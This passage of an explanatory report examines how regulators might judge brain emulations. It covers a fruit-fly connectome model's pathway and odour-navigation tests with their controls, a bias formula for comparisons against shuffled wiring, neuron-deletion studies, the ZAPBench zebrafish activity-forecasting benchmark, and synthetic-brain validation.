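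A pathway had to meet three conditions to pass:

- The target had to fire at least 0.10 spikes a second faster than it did without stimulation, and also clear a threshold based on its unstimulated activity.
- The effect in the rewired twin had to be less than half as large.
- The response had to match the living fly's behaviour, by a measure chosen beforehand.

Seven pathways passed. Sugar activated MN9, and bitter taste suppressed that response. In two tests, neurons that detect approaching objects activated the giant fibre, the cell that triggers an escape jump. One descending neuron type activated the front legs, as it does when a fly grooms, and two types of steering neuron activated the legs on one side more than the other.

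The bitter result is a good reason to write predictions down. The group had recorded that it expected this test to fail, because the most direct wiring from the bitter neurons to MN9 is mostly excitatory. Without that record, readers might assume that the modellers had picked an easy case.

The other eight pathways are more informative about what a wiring map lacks.

| Pathway | Result | Likely reason |
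|---|---|---|
| Giant fibre to the jump muscle's motor neuron | Conditional | The living connection is partly electrical, and the map records only chemical synapses |
| DNa01, a steering neuron | Conditional | It works only when the network already has some activity, and only from the left |
| DNp09, which makes flies walk forward or freeze | Conditional | It works only with background activity, and lowers leg activity instead of raising it |
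| MDN, which makes flies walk backward | Conditional | It activates leg neurons, but the model has no way to represent stepping backward |
| Sugar on the legs | Fail | It supplies only 0.02% of MN9's input |
| LC4, a detector of approaching objects, by itself | Fail | It is too weak at the chosen level of stimulation, though it works at twice that level |
| LC16, which makes flies retreat | Fail | It produces no leg activity at any level tested |
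| LC10a, involved in courtship | Fail | The rewired twin responds as well |

The group repaired the giant fibre's pathway by hand. In the connectome, the giant fibre makes only 13 chemical synapses onto the jump muscle's motor neuron, counting both sides of the body. To represent the electrical part, the group added a connection on each side equivalent to 104 synapses, a number that could not be read from the connectome. The motor neuron then fired.

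Every pathway tested onto an identified neuron conducted at some level of stimulation if it supplied at least 2% of the target's input synapses, and none did at 0.03% or less. The boundary depends on the synapse strength inherited from Shiu's model, so it may not hold in real flies. Minnick and colleagues list it among their predictions, and experimenters can test it in living animals.

Some of the passes are fragile. Like Shiu's model, this one is silent until something stimulates it. When the group gave every neuron a weak random input of two spikes a second, the response to sugar fell from 1.9 spikes a second to 0.35 and no longer passed. One of the two escape pathways and the grooming neurons still conducted signals with a background of ten spikes a second.

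### A pass in the wrong direction

The criterion for testing the steering neurons was a poor one, even though it was chosen in advance. When experimenters activate the neuron DNa02 on one side of a living fly, the fly turns towards that side. The group decided that the model would match this behaviour if the leg motor neurons on the stimulated side became more active. These neurons did become more active, so DNa02 passed, as did PFL3, another type of steering neuron.

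In the virtual body, however, more active legs take longer steps, and longer steps on the left push the fly to the right. Stimulating the left DNa02 turned the fly 269 degrees to the right in two seconds, with the odour rule switched off and no smell input. A living fly turns by shortening its steps on the inner side. A silent network can't do this because it has no activity to reduce.

With the weak background input, DNa02 reduced activity on its own side. But the effect missed the preset threshold by 0.004 spikes a second on the left and 0.055 on the right, so the group recorded a miss. If a pass required the correct direction, the count would probably be five out of 15 instead of seven.

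Writing the criteria down first stops a laboratory from moving the pass mark, but someone still has to check that the measure corresponds to the behaviour. For a steering neuron, the turn of the body would have been a better measure. It would also help if the laboratory gave a copy of its criteria to someone else. Yeyuan Liu, whose criticism of wiring comparisons is discussed below, also recorded predictions before running simulations, and points out that outsiders can't verify the timestamps on a researcher's own files.

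### Finding odours, and five controls

For the main behavioural test, the group built nine arenas with walls of increasing complexity and 32 odour sources in all. Twenty simulated flies, each with different random inputs, had 20 seconds in each arena. A fly counted as reaching a source if it came within 2.5 millimetres of it.

| Condition | Sources reached, of 32 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Intact connectome | 30.25 | 95% |
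| Rewired connectome | 5.80 | 18% |
| Mushroom body removed | 3.45 | 11% |
| Random walk at the same speed | 2.20 | 7% |
| Direct walk to the nearest source, stopping at walls | 29.00 | 91% |

The results hardly overlap. The best rewired fly reached 11 sources, and the worst intact fly reached 27.

Each control excludes a different explanation. The random walk shows how many sources a fly would find by luck, so crowded arenas can't explain the intact fly's score. The direct walk is a program that is given the location of every source. Its score shows that the arenas are easy for anything that heads the right way, and that the intact fly did about as well as this program.

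The worm-driven fly raised the possibility that any large network with the right number of connections could drive this body under these two rules. If that were true, the rewired fly should have found the odours too. It seldom did, although it walked faster than the intact fly.

The group removed the mushroom body to test whether the rest of the network and the hand-written rules were enough to find odours, and they were not. That might only mean that any large injury ruins the model, so in a separate arena with three sources the group also deleted 4,608 neurons at random, the same number as in the mushroom body. Those flies still reached 2.55 sources on average, while flies without a mushroom body reached none.

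The last control cuts off the senses. A simulated fly might succeed just by walking in wide loops that cross most of the arena, whatever it smells. The group recorded the commands that the intact network sent to the legs, turned the fly 30 degrees at the start, and replayed the commands while ignoring the network. The replayed flies reached 2% of the sources, while flies with their senses connected reached 94% from the same starting angle. The network was therefore responding to what happened in the arena, which a recording of one successful run could not have shown.

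### What the shuffle changes

Comparing a connectome with rewired controls tests only the features that the rewiring destroys. Park (2026) encountered this limitation in *Null-model treatment of the sensory-motor boundary changes an evolutionary connectome comparison*, which used simpler virtual foragers with a compressed fly connectome of 512 neuron groups. After 600 generations of evolution in the first experiment, foragers with shuffled wiring were fitter than those with the real wiring.

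The cause was a shortcut from the smell neurons to the neurons that control movement. In the real connectome, only 0.012% of the smell neurons' output goes straight to those neurons. Two standard ways of shuffling raised this to nearly 11%, which helps when the only task is to turn towards food. Park then made controls that kept every connection leaving a sensory neuron or entering a motor neuron and shuffled only the rest. The real wiring was neither clearly better nor clearly worse than these controls on average. When Park added the shortcut to the real connectome, its fitness rose in all ten repetitions.

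Minnick and colleagues used a shuffle with the same properties as one of those two, but it had the opposite effect on performance because it broke the route from the smell neurons to the mushroom body. Only 2% of the mushroom body's neurons were active in the run they recorded in full. The comparison therefore shows that some feature of the real wiring is necessary to activate the mushroom body under these rules, but not which feature. Controls like Park's, which leave the sensory and motor connections in place, would narrow it down, and a board could reasonably ask for both kinds of control.

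### One number from the mushroom body

The output rule calculates the turn and the mushroom body supplies only the valence, so the 95% is not evidence that the connectome computes how to find an odour.

The group tested this directly by fixing the valence at 1.44, about its normal value, regardless of network activity. Flies with no mushroom body then reached all three sources in every run, and rewired flies reached an average of 2.55. A fixed value of 0.7 was enough for the flies with no mushroom body. Intact flies with the valence fixed at zero walked normally but reached no sources.

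The intact network's valence was nearly as constant as these fixed values. In all 180 runs, its mushroom body output neurons averaged between 153.7 and 154.9 spikes per step, so a laboratory could replace the mushroom body with a constant for this task. Minnick and colleagues say clearly that their results don't show the connectome computing the turn, but their paper also includes the sentence "The navigation comes from the measured wiring", which could suggest otherwise to a hurried reader.

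The constant N raises a further doubt about the rewired flies. The group chose N to give the intact network a valence of about 1.44, then used the same N for the rewired networks, whose valence averaged 0.11. If the group had set N separately for the rewired networks, as it did for a modified version of the intact one, their average valence would have been about 13 times larger. Many of the rewired flies would probably then have found the odours, since they mostly did when the group fixed their valence at 1.44. Flies whose rewired networks had a negative balance would still have turned away.

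No one has reported that run, and it is the first control a board should ask for. Without it, the evidence supports only the claim that the real wiring drives the mushroom body strongly, random wiring drives it weakly, and the output rule's scale suits the strong signal. It does not establish that finding odours requires a fly's wiring.

### Success with the wrong activity inside

The mushroom body in the model that found 95% of the odours behaved quite unlike a fly's. An odour signal reaches about 4,500 neurons there, called Kenyon cells. In a living fly, 5 to 10% of these cells respond to an odour, and different odours activate different sets, which is thought to help the fly tell them apart. In the model, an odour activated 68% of the Kenyon cells. Even for two odours that shared no type of smell receptor, the sets of the most active 5% of cells were 90% the same.

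Once something had started the activity, 67% of the Kenyon cells kept firing with no smell input, because of a loop of excitation in an earlier part of the smell system. This is presumably why the valence was so steady.

One error comes from the two APL neurons, one on each side of the brain, which normally inhibit the Kenyon cells and keep their activity sparse. The software that predicts each neuron's neurotransmitter from microscope images got both cells wrong, so they excite the Kenyon cells in the model. The connectome's own annotations list the correct neurotransmitter, but Minnick and colleagues kept the wrong prediction because they wanted to test the map with the software's predictions, without correcting individual cells. Correcting it lowers the share of active Kenyon cells from 68% to 42%, which is still far too high.

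To get closer to a real fly, they made a second version, called the matched variant, in which they cut the output of 105 excitatory neurons in the earlier part of the smell system to 15% of its original level. They fixed the rule for choosing this percentage before trying different values, but the 15% is still fitted, so this version involves some tuning.

The two versions did different things, and a reader could easily credit one with the other's results.

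| | Connectome as read | Matched variant |
|---|---|---|
| Kenyon cells active for a test odour, without the body | 68% | 6% |
| Kenyon cells active in the body, odour present | 77% | 68% |
| Kenyon cells active in the body, no odour | 69% | 12% |
| Nine arenas | 95% of sources | No result reported |
| Arena with one source, before training | 20 of 20 flies reached it | 20 of 20 flies reached it |
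| Learned avoidance requires the odour during training | No | Yes |

The version that navigated the nine arenas was the connectome as read, with the unrealistic mushroom body and the wrongly signed neurons. The matched variant approached a single source, but there is no evidence of how it would perform with the walls. Its activity also stops being realistic in the body, because the input rule makes every smell neuron fire at once, whereas a real odour activates only some of them. 68% of the variant's Kenyon cells then respond.

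A board would have given this fly an excellent fidelity score if it had looked only at behaviour, and a failing one if it had looked only at the Kenyon cells. Both results are correct, and averaging them would hide the useful finding that this behaviour does not depend on realistic activity in the mushroom body.

### Learning to avoid a smell

The last experiment comes closer than Eon's video to one of Birch's markers of sentience, since he mentions animals that learn to avoid a place where something bad happened. The group let certain synapses in the mushroom body weaken whenever a simulated reinforcement signal was on, as the equivalent synapses do when a fly learns to associate a smell with a shock. After six training episodes with the odour present, the 20 flies turned away from its source and none reached it.

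In the connectome as read, simulated flies that received the reinforcement without any odour later avoided the odour as much as flies trained with it, because their Kenyon cells fired all the time. The avoidance was therefore not learning about the odour. In the matched variant, reinforcement alone changed almost nothing and only flies trained with the odour avoided it, which is the pattern an experimenter would look for in a living fly.

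But the avoidance also depends on the output rule. The group tried using the total number of spikes from all the output neurons as the valence. A total can't be negative, so the virtual fly could never turn away. When reinforcement reached all the relevant synapses, they weakened, but 19 of 20 trained flies still walked to the source. The avoidance appeared only when the rule subtracted one group of neurons from the other and the reinforcement reached only the parts of the mushroom body involved in unpleasant memories.

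Biologists have good evidence for both choices, but the same network with the same kind of synaptic change shows the marker under one rule and not the other. The reinforcement was also only a signal that the experimenters switched on, and nothing in the virtual world harmed the fly. A panel applying Birch's test would have to decide whether to credit the avoidance to the copied brain or to the few lines of code that translate its activity into turns.

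### Three ways to tune a model and its controls

In November 2026, Liu published a more general objection to arguments that the real wiring beats the shuffled wiring. Modellers usually adjust the values that a connectome leaves out until the model with the real wiring works. If they give the same values to the shuffled version, it may do badly only because the values don't suit it.

Liu (2026), in *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*, separates three ways of making the comparison:

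- **Shared tuning.** The modeller finds values that make the real wiring work and uses the same values for the controls. This is the usual practice.
- **Separate tuning.** The modeller looks for the best values for each wiring independently.
- **Constrained tuning.** The modeller tunes each wiring separately, but only within the range that independent measurements of living animals allow.

Liu applied them to several claims about fly circuits. In the table, a positive number means the real wiring scored higher than the shuffled wiring. The maximum score is 1.

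| Claim | Shared | Separate | Constrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiring from Kenyon cells to output neurons improves memory | +0.09 | +0.09 | −0.09 |
| Separate dopamine signals for reward and punishment improve memory | +0.22 | +0.40 | +0.22 |
| Head-direction wiring holds a heading in the dark | +0.72 | At least +0.59 | No suitable measurements |

The result in the first row reverses depending on one unmeasured value, the share of active Kenyon cells that are of the α′β′ type. The model with the real wiring learned best when this share was low, so tuning it to learn selected low shares. At those shares, the real wiring also beat the shuffled wiring. But recordings suggest that α′β′ cells are the most excitable Kenyon cells, so their share of active cells should be higher than their 17.7% share of all Kenyon cells. In that range, the shuffled wiring beat the real wiring.

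Liu found that a gap in the model is a more plausible explanation than a fly remembering better with its wiring scrambled. Brain imaging published in 2026 implies a share of about 44%. When Liu used values near that, the model with the real wiring learned adequately in only one of 120 settings. Flies do learn, so the model must be missing something. A board that saw only the usual comparison would not have discovered this.

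The head-direction result held up much better. Liu modelled 155 neurons of the fly's compass, where a patch of activity marks the heading, and tried 400 combinations of unmeasured values. The real wiring kept the patch in place in the dark for 42% of them. A fully rewired circuit did so for none, and tuning it separately didn't make it work. Constrained tuning was not possible here, so the claim has passed two comparisons instead of three, but a circuit like this would be a good place to start for a laboratory that wants to prove its wiring matters.

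Liu also tested the visual model that Eon used, and the result shows how unfair it can be to compare networks using shared values. Liu rotated all the model's connections by 180 degrees. The rotated network can do the original task almost as well, which Liu proved by calculating settings that let it do so. But with the original settings, it scored worse than networks with scrambled connections in all 50 versions of the model.

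### How large the bias can be

Liu also derived a formula for the advantage that shared tuning gives the real wiring when the wiring actually makes no difference:

bias = σ(1 − ρ)λ(α)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the scores across possible settings, and ρ is the correlation between the two wirings' scores. If ρ is 1, every setting suits both wirings equally and the bias is zero. The last term depends on how selective the modeller was. If a fraction p of settings makes the real wiring pass, then

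α = Φ⁻¹(1 − p) and λ(α) = φ(α) / p

where φ is the bell curve of the normal distribution and Φ is the area under it to the left of a point. So α is the pass mark, measured in standard deviations from the average, and λ is how far above average the passing settings are, in the same units.

Suppose the scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, the correlation is 0.5, and one setting in five passes. Then p = 0.2, α is about 0.84, φ(α) is about 0.28, and λ is 0.28 / 0.2 = 1.4. The bias is

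0.1 × (1 − 0.5) × 1.4 = 0.07

The real wiring would therefore appear ahead by 0.07 even though the two wirings are equally good. A bias of that size would make up most of an effect like the +0.09 in Liu's first row. In a stricter search, where one setting in 20 passed, λ would be about 2.06 and the bias about 0.10.

The formula assumes that scores are normally distributed and that the modeller selects settings using the same score as the comparison. Liu checked it with placebo comparisons, in which a shuffled network is substituted for the real one. The measured bias was about 0.016 for the mushroom body and up to 0.18 for the head-direction circuit, and the formula predicted each to within 40%. A laboratory could run the same placebo test with its own model and subtract the measured bias, or at least report it.

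### How far this touches an untuned model

If nobody selects among settings, every setting passes, so p is 1, λ is zero and the formula gives no bias. This is the main advantage of Minnick and colleagues' approach, and most of their comparisons benefit from it because nobody chose the model's values to make a fly find odours.

Two values are exceptions. The synapse strength gives the rewired twin in the sugar test the disadvantage that Liu describes, though probably a small one, since Shiu's model tolerated a 30% change in that value. The constant N is a more serious problem. Success in the arenas depends on it, and the group set it from the intact network's activity in the same body, then used the same value for the rewired networks.

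The kind of selection Liu's formula describes could not produce the whole gap between 95% and 18%. With a correlation of 0.5 and one setting in five passing, a bias of 0.77 would require a standard deviation (σ) of 1.1, but scores between 0 and 1 can't have one above 0.5. However, N didn't come from a search through many settings, so the formula barely applies to it. Only running the rewired flies with their own N would show whether the choice of N explains the gap.

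Leaving a model untuned also doesn't make its values right. Liu's last check is whether the model still does the task when its physiology agrees with measurements from living animals. The connectome as read doesn't meet that condition, because 68% of its Kenyon cells respond to an odour. The obvious next experiment would test the matched variant in the nine arenas, with an input rule that activates only some of the smell neurons and with N set separately for the intact and rewired versions. If the intact version still did much better than the rewired one, the case that the wiring matters for this behaviour would be much stronger.

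Liu considers a verdict at any single setting weak evidence. A laboratory that publishes an untuned model has tested one setting, which may be unusual. The best submission to a regulator would include both an untuned run, which no one can accuse of having been adjusted to succeed, and runs across a range of plausible settings, with the share in which the real wiring outperforms the rewired controls.

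### How few neurons one behaviour needs

Even if the real wiring beat the rewired controls in a fair test, that would not show how much of the simulated brain contributed. To get some idea of this, Minnick and colleagues randomly deleted neurons that the two rules do not use directly. Flies in the three-source arena still reached 2.5 sources on average with 20% of these neurons deleted, but only 0.3 with half deleted. Which neurons are missing matters much more than how many, since deleting the 1% with the most synapses stopped the flies from reaching any sources.

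Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues (2026), in *ApproxBrain*, pursued the question further in another group's model of walking. The model contains 4,604 neurons from a fly's nerve cord, including 144 motor neurons. The test is whether stimulating one neuron makes the motor neurons produce the rhythm of walking. The other group had already reported that a much smaller circuit keeps the rhythm. Mahdavi and colleagues checked this with 32 random draws of the model's unmeasured values that they had not used in their own search.

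| Neurons kept | Number | Draws with a walking rhythm |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulated neuron and motor neurons only | 145 | 0 of 32 |
| Those plus three particular interneurons | 148 | 32 of 32 |
| The same 148 without any one of the three | 147 | 0 of 32 |
| The 145 plus three random neurons | 148 | 0 of 32 |

So 148 neurons, or 3% of the model, are enough to pass this test. It would not detect whether the other 4,456 were missing or wired wrongly.

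Mahdavi and colleagues warn that the benchmark is circular, because the other group found the small circuit with the same simulator and the same definition of success. It doesn't follow that a living fly could walk with 148 neurons. The small circuit reportedly keeps the rhythm but no longer steps faster when the stimulus gets stronger, so a more demanding test would distinguish the two models.

The group tried something similar on a model of a male fly's entire nervous system, with 176,422 neurons. A reduced model with only the 18,752 sensory and motor neurons failed every time, but adding 93 others was enough to pass. The tolerance was very loose, because a reduced model could lose up to half its score for matching the full model's motor output and still pass, and the one that passed lost 46%. Randomly chosen neurons did worse, even when there were eight times as many.

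These results show that it is risky to judge a whole-brain claim by one behaviour. They also reveal a loophole in any rule that counts neurons. If a tripwire applied at 90% of an animal's neurons, a laboratory could delete a fifth of them, choosing ones that affect nothing the board measures, and stay below the threshold with a program that behaves the same.

Testing more behaviours helps, because different behaviours depend on different neurons. When Mahdavi and colleagues kept the same walking model but changed the definition of success from a strong average rhythm to a rhythm in enough separate motor neurons, the search kept ten interneurons for one task and four for the other, with only three in common. A board could therefore ask a laboratory to delete neurons until each behaviour fails, and to report which neurons each behaviour needs. If the lists for feeding, walking, grooming and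 learning together covered only a few hundred cells, the laboratory would have evidence for a few working circuits but very little about the rest of the brain.

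## The zebrafish benchmark for predicting brain activity

Since a few hundred neurons may be enough to pass a test of behaviour, a board might prefer to compare the activity of a model's neurons with that of a living brain. Zebrafish larvae are small and transparent, and are the only vertebrates in which researchers can record nearly the whole brain at once, cell by cell. *ZAPBench* (Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues, 2025) turns one such recording into a public test of how well a program can predict the brain's upcoming activity.

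### One larva, two hours and nine conditions

Researchers from Google, Harvard University and the Janelia Research Campus used a six-day-old zebrafish larva, genetically modified so that its neurons glowed more brightly when active. They paralysed it, held it in a jelly and scanned its brain with a sheet of laser light about once every 0.9 seconds for two hours, producing 7,879 three-dimensional images. Software then outlined 71,721 probable neurons and measured the brightness of each in every image.

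Meanwhile, a projector showed moving patterns beneath the fish. The fish couldn't swim, but electrodes picked up the commands its nerves sent to the tail, and a computer could use them to move the pattern as if the fish were swimming. In one condition, stripes drifted forward and the researchers changed how far each attempted swim carried the fish. In another, the fish's efforts had no effect on the stripes for 15 minutes, which tends to make larvae give up. The other seven conditions used moving dots, flashes, differences in light between left and right, stripes drifting in several directions, rotating stripes, short pushes forward, and darkness.

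These conditions cover only part of what a larva can do. At this age it can already hunt small prey and remember dangerous places, as Lückmann and Januszewski (2025) point out in *Improving brain models with ZAPBench*. The benchmark does not test memory for dangerous places, which is close to one of Birch's markers of sentience.

For eight of the nine conditions, modellers can train on 70% of the data and use another 10% to choose between versions of a model, while the remaining 20% is held out for the final test. The group reserved the whole ninth condition, in which the left and right sides of the view become light or dark, to test how well models predict brain activity during a stimulus they weren't trained on.

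To make a forecast, a program receives either the last 4 images, which cover less than four seconds, or the last 256, which cover nearly four minutes. It must then predict the brightness of every neuron in the next 32 images, or about half a minute. It may also use the stimulus and the neurons' positions. The score is the mean absolute error:

error = (1/N) · Σ |predicted brightness − recorded brightness|

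N is the number of neurons, and the sum runs over all of them. The group calculates the error separately for each of the 32 steps and averages it over every possible starting point in the test data. Brightness is measured relative to each neuron's baseline, so an error of 0.03 means the predictions were off by 3% of the baseline on average.

### How well programs predict the fish

The benchmark includes two simple rules for comparison. The averaging rule predicts that each neuron will stay at its recent average. The lookup rule predicts the neuron's average response at the same point in other repetitions of the stimulus, regardless of what the brain is doing now. Most trained models beat both rules overall, but the lookup rule is hard to beat in some settings. For example, when models started from 4 images, only 53 of 120 runs beat it at the end of the half-minute prediction.

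*Forecasting Whole-Brain Neuronal Activity from Volumetric Video* (Immer, Lueckmann and colleagues, 2025) presents the best of the original models for short contexts. The model works directly on the three-dimensional images. Given 4 images, its average error was about 0.027. At the first forecast step, its error was about 8% lower than that of the best model that used a separate brightness record for each neuron.

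Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues (2025), in *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*, then had a language model write forecasting programs and repeatedly improve them. The best program beat the video model at every step except the first, where another program from the same system was most accurate. Both programs trained in under two hours on a single graphics processor, while the video model needed 36 hours on 16 more powerful ones.

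| Forecaster | What it uses | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging rule | Each neuron's recent activity | Most trained models beat it |
| Lookup rule | The stimulus | Competitive half a minute ahead when models start from 4 images |
| Time-Mix | Each neuron's own past, separately | About as good as the video model from 256 images |
| Video model | Three-dimensional images | Best original model from 4 images |
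| AI-written programs | Each neuron's past and a learned summary of the whole brain | Best of these from 4 images |
| AI-written biophysical model | Simulated membrane currents, with a learned correction for the other neurons | Behind the video model, similar to the simpler ones |

Time-Mix is the most informative of these for a board. It forecasts each neuron's activity from that neuron's own past, without using data from the other 71,720. It therefore contains no circuit, yet with four minutes of context it does about as well as the video model.

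Immer and colleagues also found that the arrangement of cells in the brain contributes little to the score. They randomly reassigned the neurons' brightness records to different positions and retrained the video model. Its error rose about 2%, from 0.0267 to 0.0272.

None of these models used the fish's connectome, so the published scores can't show whether the wiring improves forecasts of a real fish. After the recording, the group imaged the same brain with an electron microscope so that modellers could eventually combine one animal's activity and wiring. Carboncopies's December newsletter (2025) said a full zebrafish connectome was already available through ZAPBench. But in February, *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski, 2026) still described the connectome's release as upcoming.

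### Accurate forecasts from the wrong circuit

The same 2026 paper tests the idea on simZFish, a virtual larva whose circuit the researchers could inspect directly. The circuit controls how the larva swims and turns when the scene around it moves. The task was to forecast the activity of 36 neural units over 256 milliseconds. The training and ordinary test data came from three kinds of visual motion, and the researchers held out a fourth.

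They again had a language model write and improve programs, which did not require any information about the wiring. The best program's error on the ordinary test was nearly ten times smaller than that of standard forecasting models, but its internal connections were wrong. In the virtual fish, a group of units that combines signals from both eyes receives them from an earlier visual area. The program made little use of this input and relied on connections among the later units, although the virtual fish has no such connections. Its accuracy dropped sharply on the fourth kind of motion.

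In another search, the language model also received a description of the circuit's organisation, including which units connect but not how strongly. The best program from this search was much more accurate on the unfamiliar motion. It also correctly reproduced which connections excite and which inhibit, and roughly how strong they are. Lueckmann and colleagues measured how a small change in each unit affects the others, and the program's error on this measure was more than 30 times smaller than that of the program written without the wiring.

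This is good evidence that wiring can help a modeller find the right mechanism, but the conditions were favourable. The researchers could observe every unit without noise, and the description included what the inputs do as well as which units connect. A real connectome doesn't include what the inputs do, and the real recording has about 2,000 times as many neurons.

A good ZAPBench score therefore shows only that a program can extend a recording of this larva's brain activity by half a minute, mostly under familiar stimuli, when given several seconds or minutes of real activity to start from. It is not evidence that the program could keep going on its own or that it generates activity through the right internal mechanisms, and an emulation of the fish would have to do both.

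### Why a faithful model can score badly

The virtual fish also showed the opposite error, in which a correct model scores badly. Lueckmann and colleagues used the fish's true circuit to forecast from past activity without the visual input, and its error was higher than the averaging rule's. The circuit's activity dies away without input, but the moving scene had kept it going in the virtual fish. Once the circuit received the input, its error fell to the limit of the computer's rounding.

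ZAPBench supplies the visual stimulus, but a real larva also smells, hears and feels things that nobody recorded. If one of these changed its brain activity, even a faithful model would mispredict the activity without that information.

The ZAPBench paper (Lueckmann et al.) lists several faults in the recording. The microscope scans once every 0.9 seconds, which is about a hundred times too slow to follow the fastest spiking in zebrafish. The recorded brightness tracks calcium in each cell's nucleus, which changes more slowly than the cell's voltage. A model that produced every spike correctly would still have to convert spikes into brightness, and any error in that conversion would worsen its score. The microscope also adds flickering stripes about as wide as a cell, the software sometimes merges two neurons or splits one, and some cells on the underside of the brain are missing.

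In the virtual fish, random noise partly determines when each swim begins, so even a model with the true circuit could not predict exactly when the fish would swim. To avoid this problem, the researchers gave the models the swim times as input. A model of a real brain might produce swims at the right rate and of the right length but at different times, and the benchmark would penalise it for each mistimed swim.

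In their review of simplified brain models, *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics*, Bossard, Bekri and Destexhe (2026) argue that a model can miss the exact course of activity and still reproduce the averages and variability that matter for a given question. A board therefore has to decide which features of the activity matter before choosing a score.

### Where to set a pass mark

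Because brains are partly random, even a perfect forecaster would make some errors, and nobody knows how low the error on ZAPBench could go. Researchers usually estimate this limit by repeating a stimulus and measuring how much the responses differ. Immer and colleagues say the recording contains too few repetitions for the standard methods. One condition, for example, tests each of its three delays only three times.

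The recording also covers only one fish, so it can't show how much larvae differ. Lueckmann and colleagues expect models trained on it to do worse on other fish, because zebrafish brains are not wired identically. Immer and colleagues found some indirect evidence of such differences. Pretraining their video model on recordings of eight other larvae did not improve its forecasts for this fish, but adding about 14% more data from the same fish did. They suspect that the signal and noise differed between recordings, so the result may be due to the microscopy as much as to differences between the brains.

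An invented example shows why both kinds of variation matter. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from ZAPBench. Suppose a board shows the same stimulus to many larvae, many times each, and measures the response of one type of neuron. Within each fish, the response varies from trial to trial with a standard deviation of 0.020. The fishes' own average responses also differ, with a standard deviation of 0.030. If both follow a bell curve, then

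error ≈ 0.8 · s

where s is the standard deviation of the difference between the prediction and the recording. Independent sources of variation add as squares. If the board uses one trial to predict another from the same fish, both trials vary, so s = √(0.020² + 0.020²) = 0.028 and the error is about 0.023.

| What the board uses to predict a new trial from one fish | s | Error |
|---|---|---|
| That fish's exact average response | 0.020 | 0.016 |
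| Another trial from the same fish | 0.028 | 0.023 |
| The average response of all larvae | 0.036 | 0.029 |
| One trial from a different larva | 0.051 | 0.041 |

If the variation between trials is unpredictable, no model can achieve an error below 0.016, so a tripwire that required an error of 0.010 would never trigger.

The living fish would fail a pass mark of 0.020, because its own repeat trial has an error of 0.023. An exact emulation run once would also fail, because it would have its own random variation. But a program that only replayed a stored list of the fish's average responses would pass.

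The board could avoid this by running the model many times and scoring the average of the runs, which would bring an exact emulation's score close to 0.016. The board should also check that single runs vary about as much as the fish does, because a stored average does not vary. Lueckmann and colleagues similarly recommend also measuring whether the predicted activity has realistic rhythms and a realistic spread of values.

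If the rule is about species, the most natural standard is another zebrafish. In the example, a second larva has an error of 0.041, so a pass mark below that would exclude some real zebrafish. But the stored average of all larvae would also pass, with an error of 0.029, so this standard still needs the separate check on variation. With real fish, the board would probably have to compare types of neuron or brain regions, since a neuron in one larva may have no exact counterpart in another.

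Such a standard needs recordings from at least several fish, and suitable ones exist. *CAPT*, a forecasting model from July 2026, uses a dataset of 15 sessions from 12 larvae. It predicts about eight seconds of activity from eight seconds of past activity. Before using these recordings to set a pass mark, a board would still have to separate differences between brains from differences between sessions.

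The board would also have to choose how to present the error. A quiet brain is easier to predict, so a laboratory could get a low error by choosing a recording with little activity. Dividing a model's error by that of the averaging rule on the same data would make this harder. The board should also ask for separate results for each brain region, because one average over 71,721 neurons can hide a failure in a single region. On ZAPBench, errors tend to be larger in the pallium, a region at the top and front of the brain that probably contributes to learning and memory.

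### Brain-Score and synthetic brains

Brain-Score, which Martin Schrimpf and colleagues developed to compare artificial neural networks with the primate visual system, ranks networks by their average result across many tests. Some tests compare a network's internal activity with brain recordings, and others compare its behaviour, such as the mistakes it makes in recognising objects. Averaging makes it harder for a network to rank highly by doing well on a single measure, but it can also hide a serious failure, as with Linssen and Koene's tests. The recordings cover only a small part of the brain, and networks trained only to label photographs have scored well, so a high Brain-Score is no better evidence of an emulation than a high ZAPBench score.

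The Carboncopies foundation is working on a different problem, which is how to test whether a method for reconstructing brains works at all. With a real brain, nobody has the right answer to compare the result with. In *The Brain Emulation Challenge*, the foundation therefore generates virtual brain tissue in which it has chosen every cell and connection. It then simulates the data a laboratory would get from such tissue, including electron microscope images. Entrants use the data to reconstruct the circuit, and the foundation compares their version with the original on structure, activity and success at the circuit's task. The tissue gets more complicated with each level of the challenge.

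The Carboncopies foundation has good reason to start with simple cases. In 2017, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a microprocessor and could not recover its logic, although engineers understand it completely. In December 2025, Carboncopies wrote that no validated working model existed of any brain, even a brain with a few hundred neurons, and that it was still preparing to launch the challenge.

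A method that succeeds on synthetic tissue may still fail on a real brain. The tissue contains only the mechanisms its designers included, so if they left out signalling outside synapses, a method that misses such signalling could still score perfectly. Failure is more informative, because a method that can't recover a simple circuit from clean data is unlikely to recover the circuits in a fish's brain.

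A board could use synthetic brains to check its own tests. It would enter two models of a virtual fish, the true circuit and a forecaster built without any circuit, and see whether the test could tell them apart. The simZFish results suggest that a test that withheld the visual input would fail this check, because it would rank the true circuit below the averaging rule. They also suggest that, with the visual input, both models would do very well on familiar stimuli but differ clearly on an unfamiliar one.

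### Adding behaviour and perturbations

The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* recommends testing a model's predicted activity, its behaviour in a body, and its response to perturbations such as switching neurons on or off. Existing models show why a board would need all three kinds of test.

The virtual larva simZFish would do well on a test of behaviour, because it swims and turns in much the same proportions as real larvae when patterns move around it. But it would fail a test of activity across the whole brain, because it models one visual reflex with a small circuit and has no counterpart for most of the 71,721 neurons in the recording.

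Time-Mix predicts activity well across the whole brain, but it has no body and no connections between neurons, so switching off one neuron in the model would not change its forecasts for the others. In a living fish, switching off a well-connected neuron would normally affect others, so even a simple perturbation test would distinguish the model from a real brain.

Perturbations can also distinguish between models that fit the same recordings but have different internal values. A laboratory would first freeze its model and predict what happens when experimenters silence a chosen group of neurons. The experimenters would then silence those neurons in living larvae and compare the results with the prediction.

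The ZAPBench recording can't provide that comparison, because the researchers changed only what the fish saw. They can't test the same fish again, because they had to preserve and slice its brain to image its wiring. The perturbation data will have to come from other larvae, and the board will need enough larvae to measure how much the effect of silencing the same type of neuron varies from fish to fish.

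## Mouse brain models assembled from parts

A mouse has several hundred times as many neurons as a larval zebrafish, and nobody has yet built a model of a whole mouse brain. A tripwire would matter most in practice for mice, because few people doubt that they can suffer and laboratories hope to run some experiments on simulated mice instead of living ones. So far, different groups have modeled parts of the mouse brain for different purposes and compared their models with different data.

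### The existing parts

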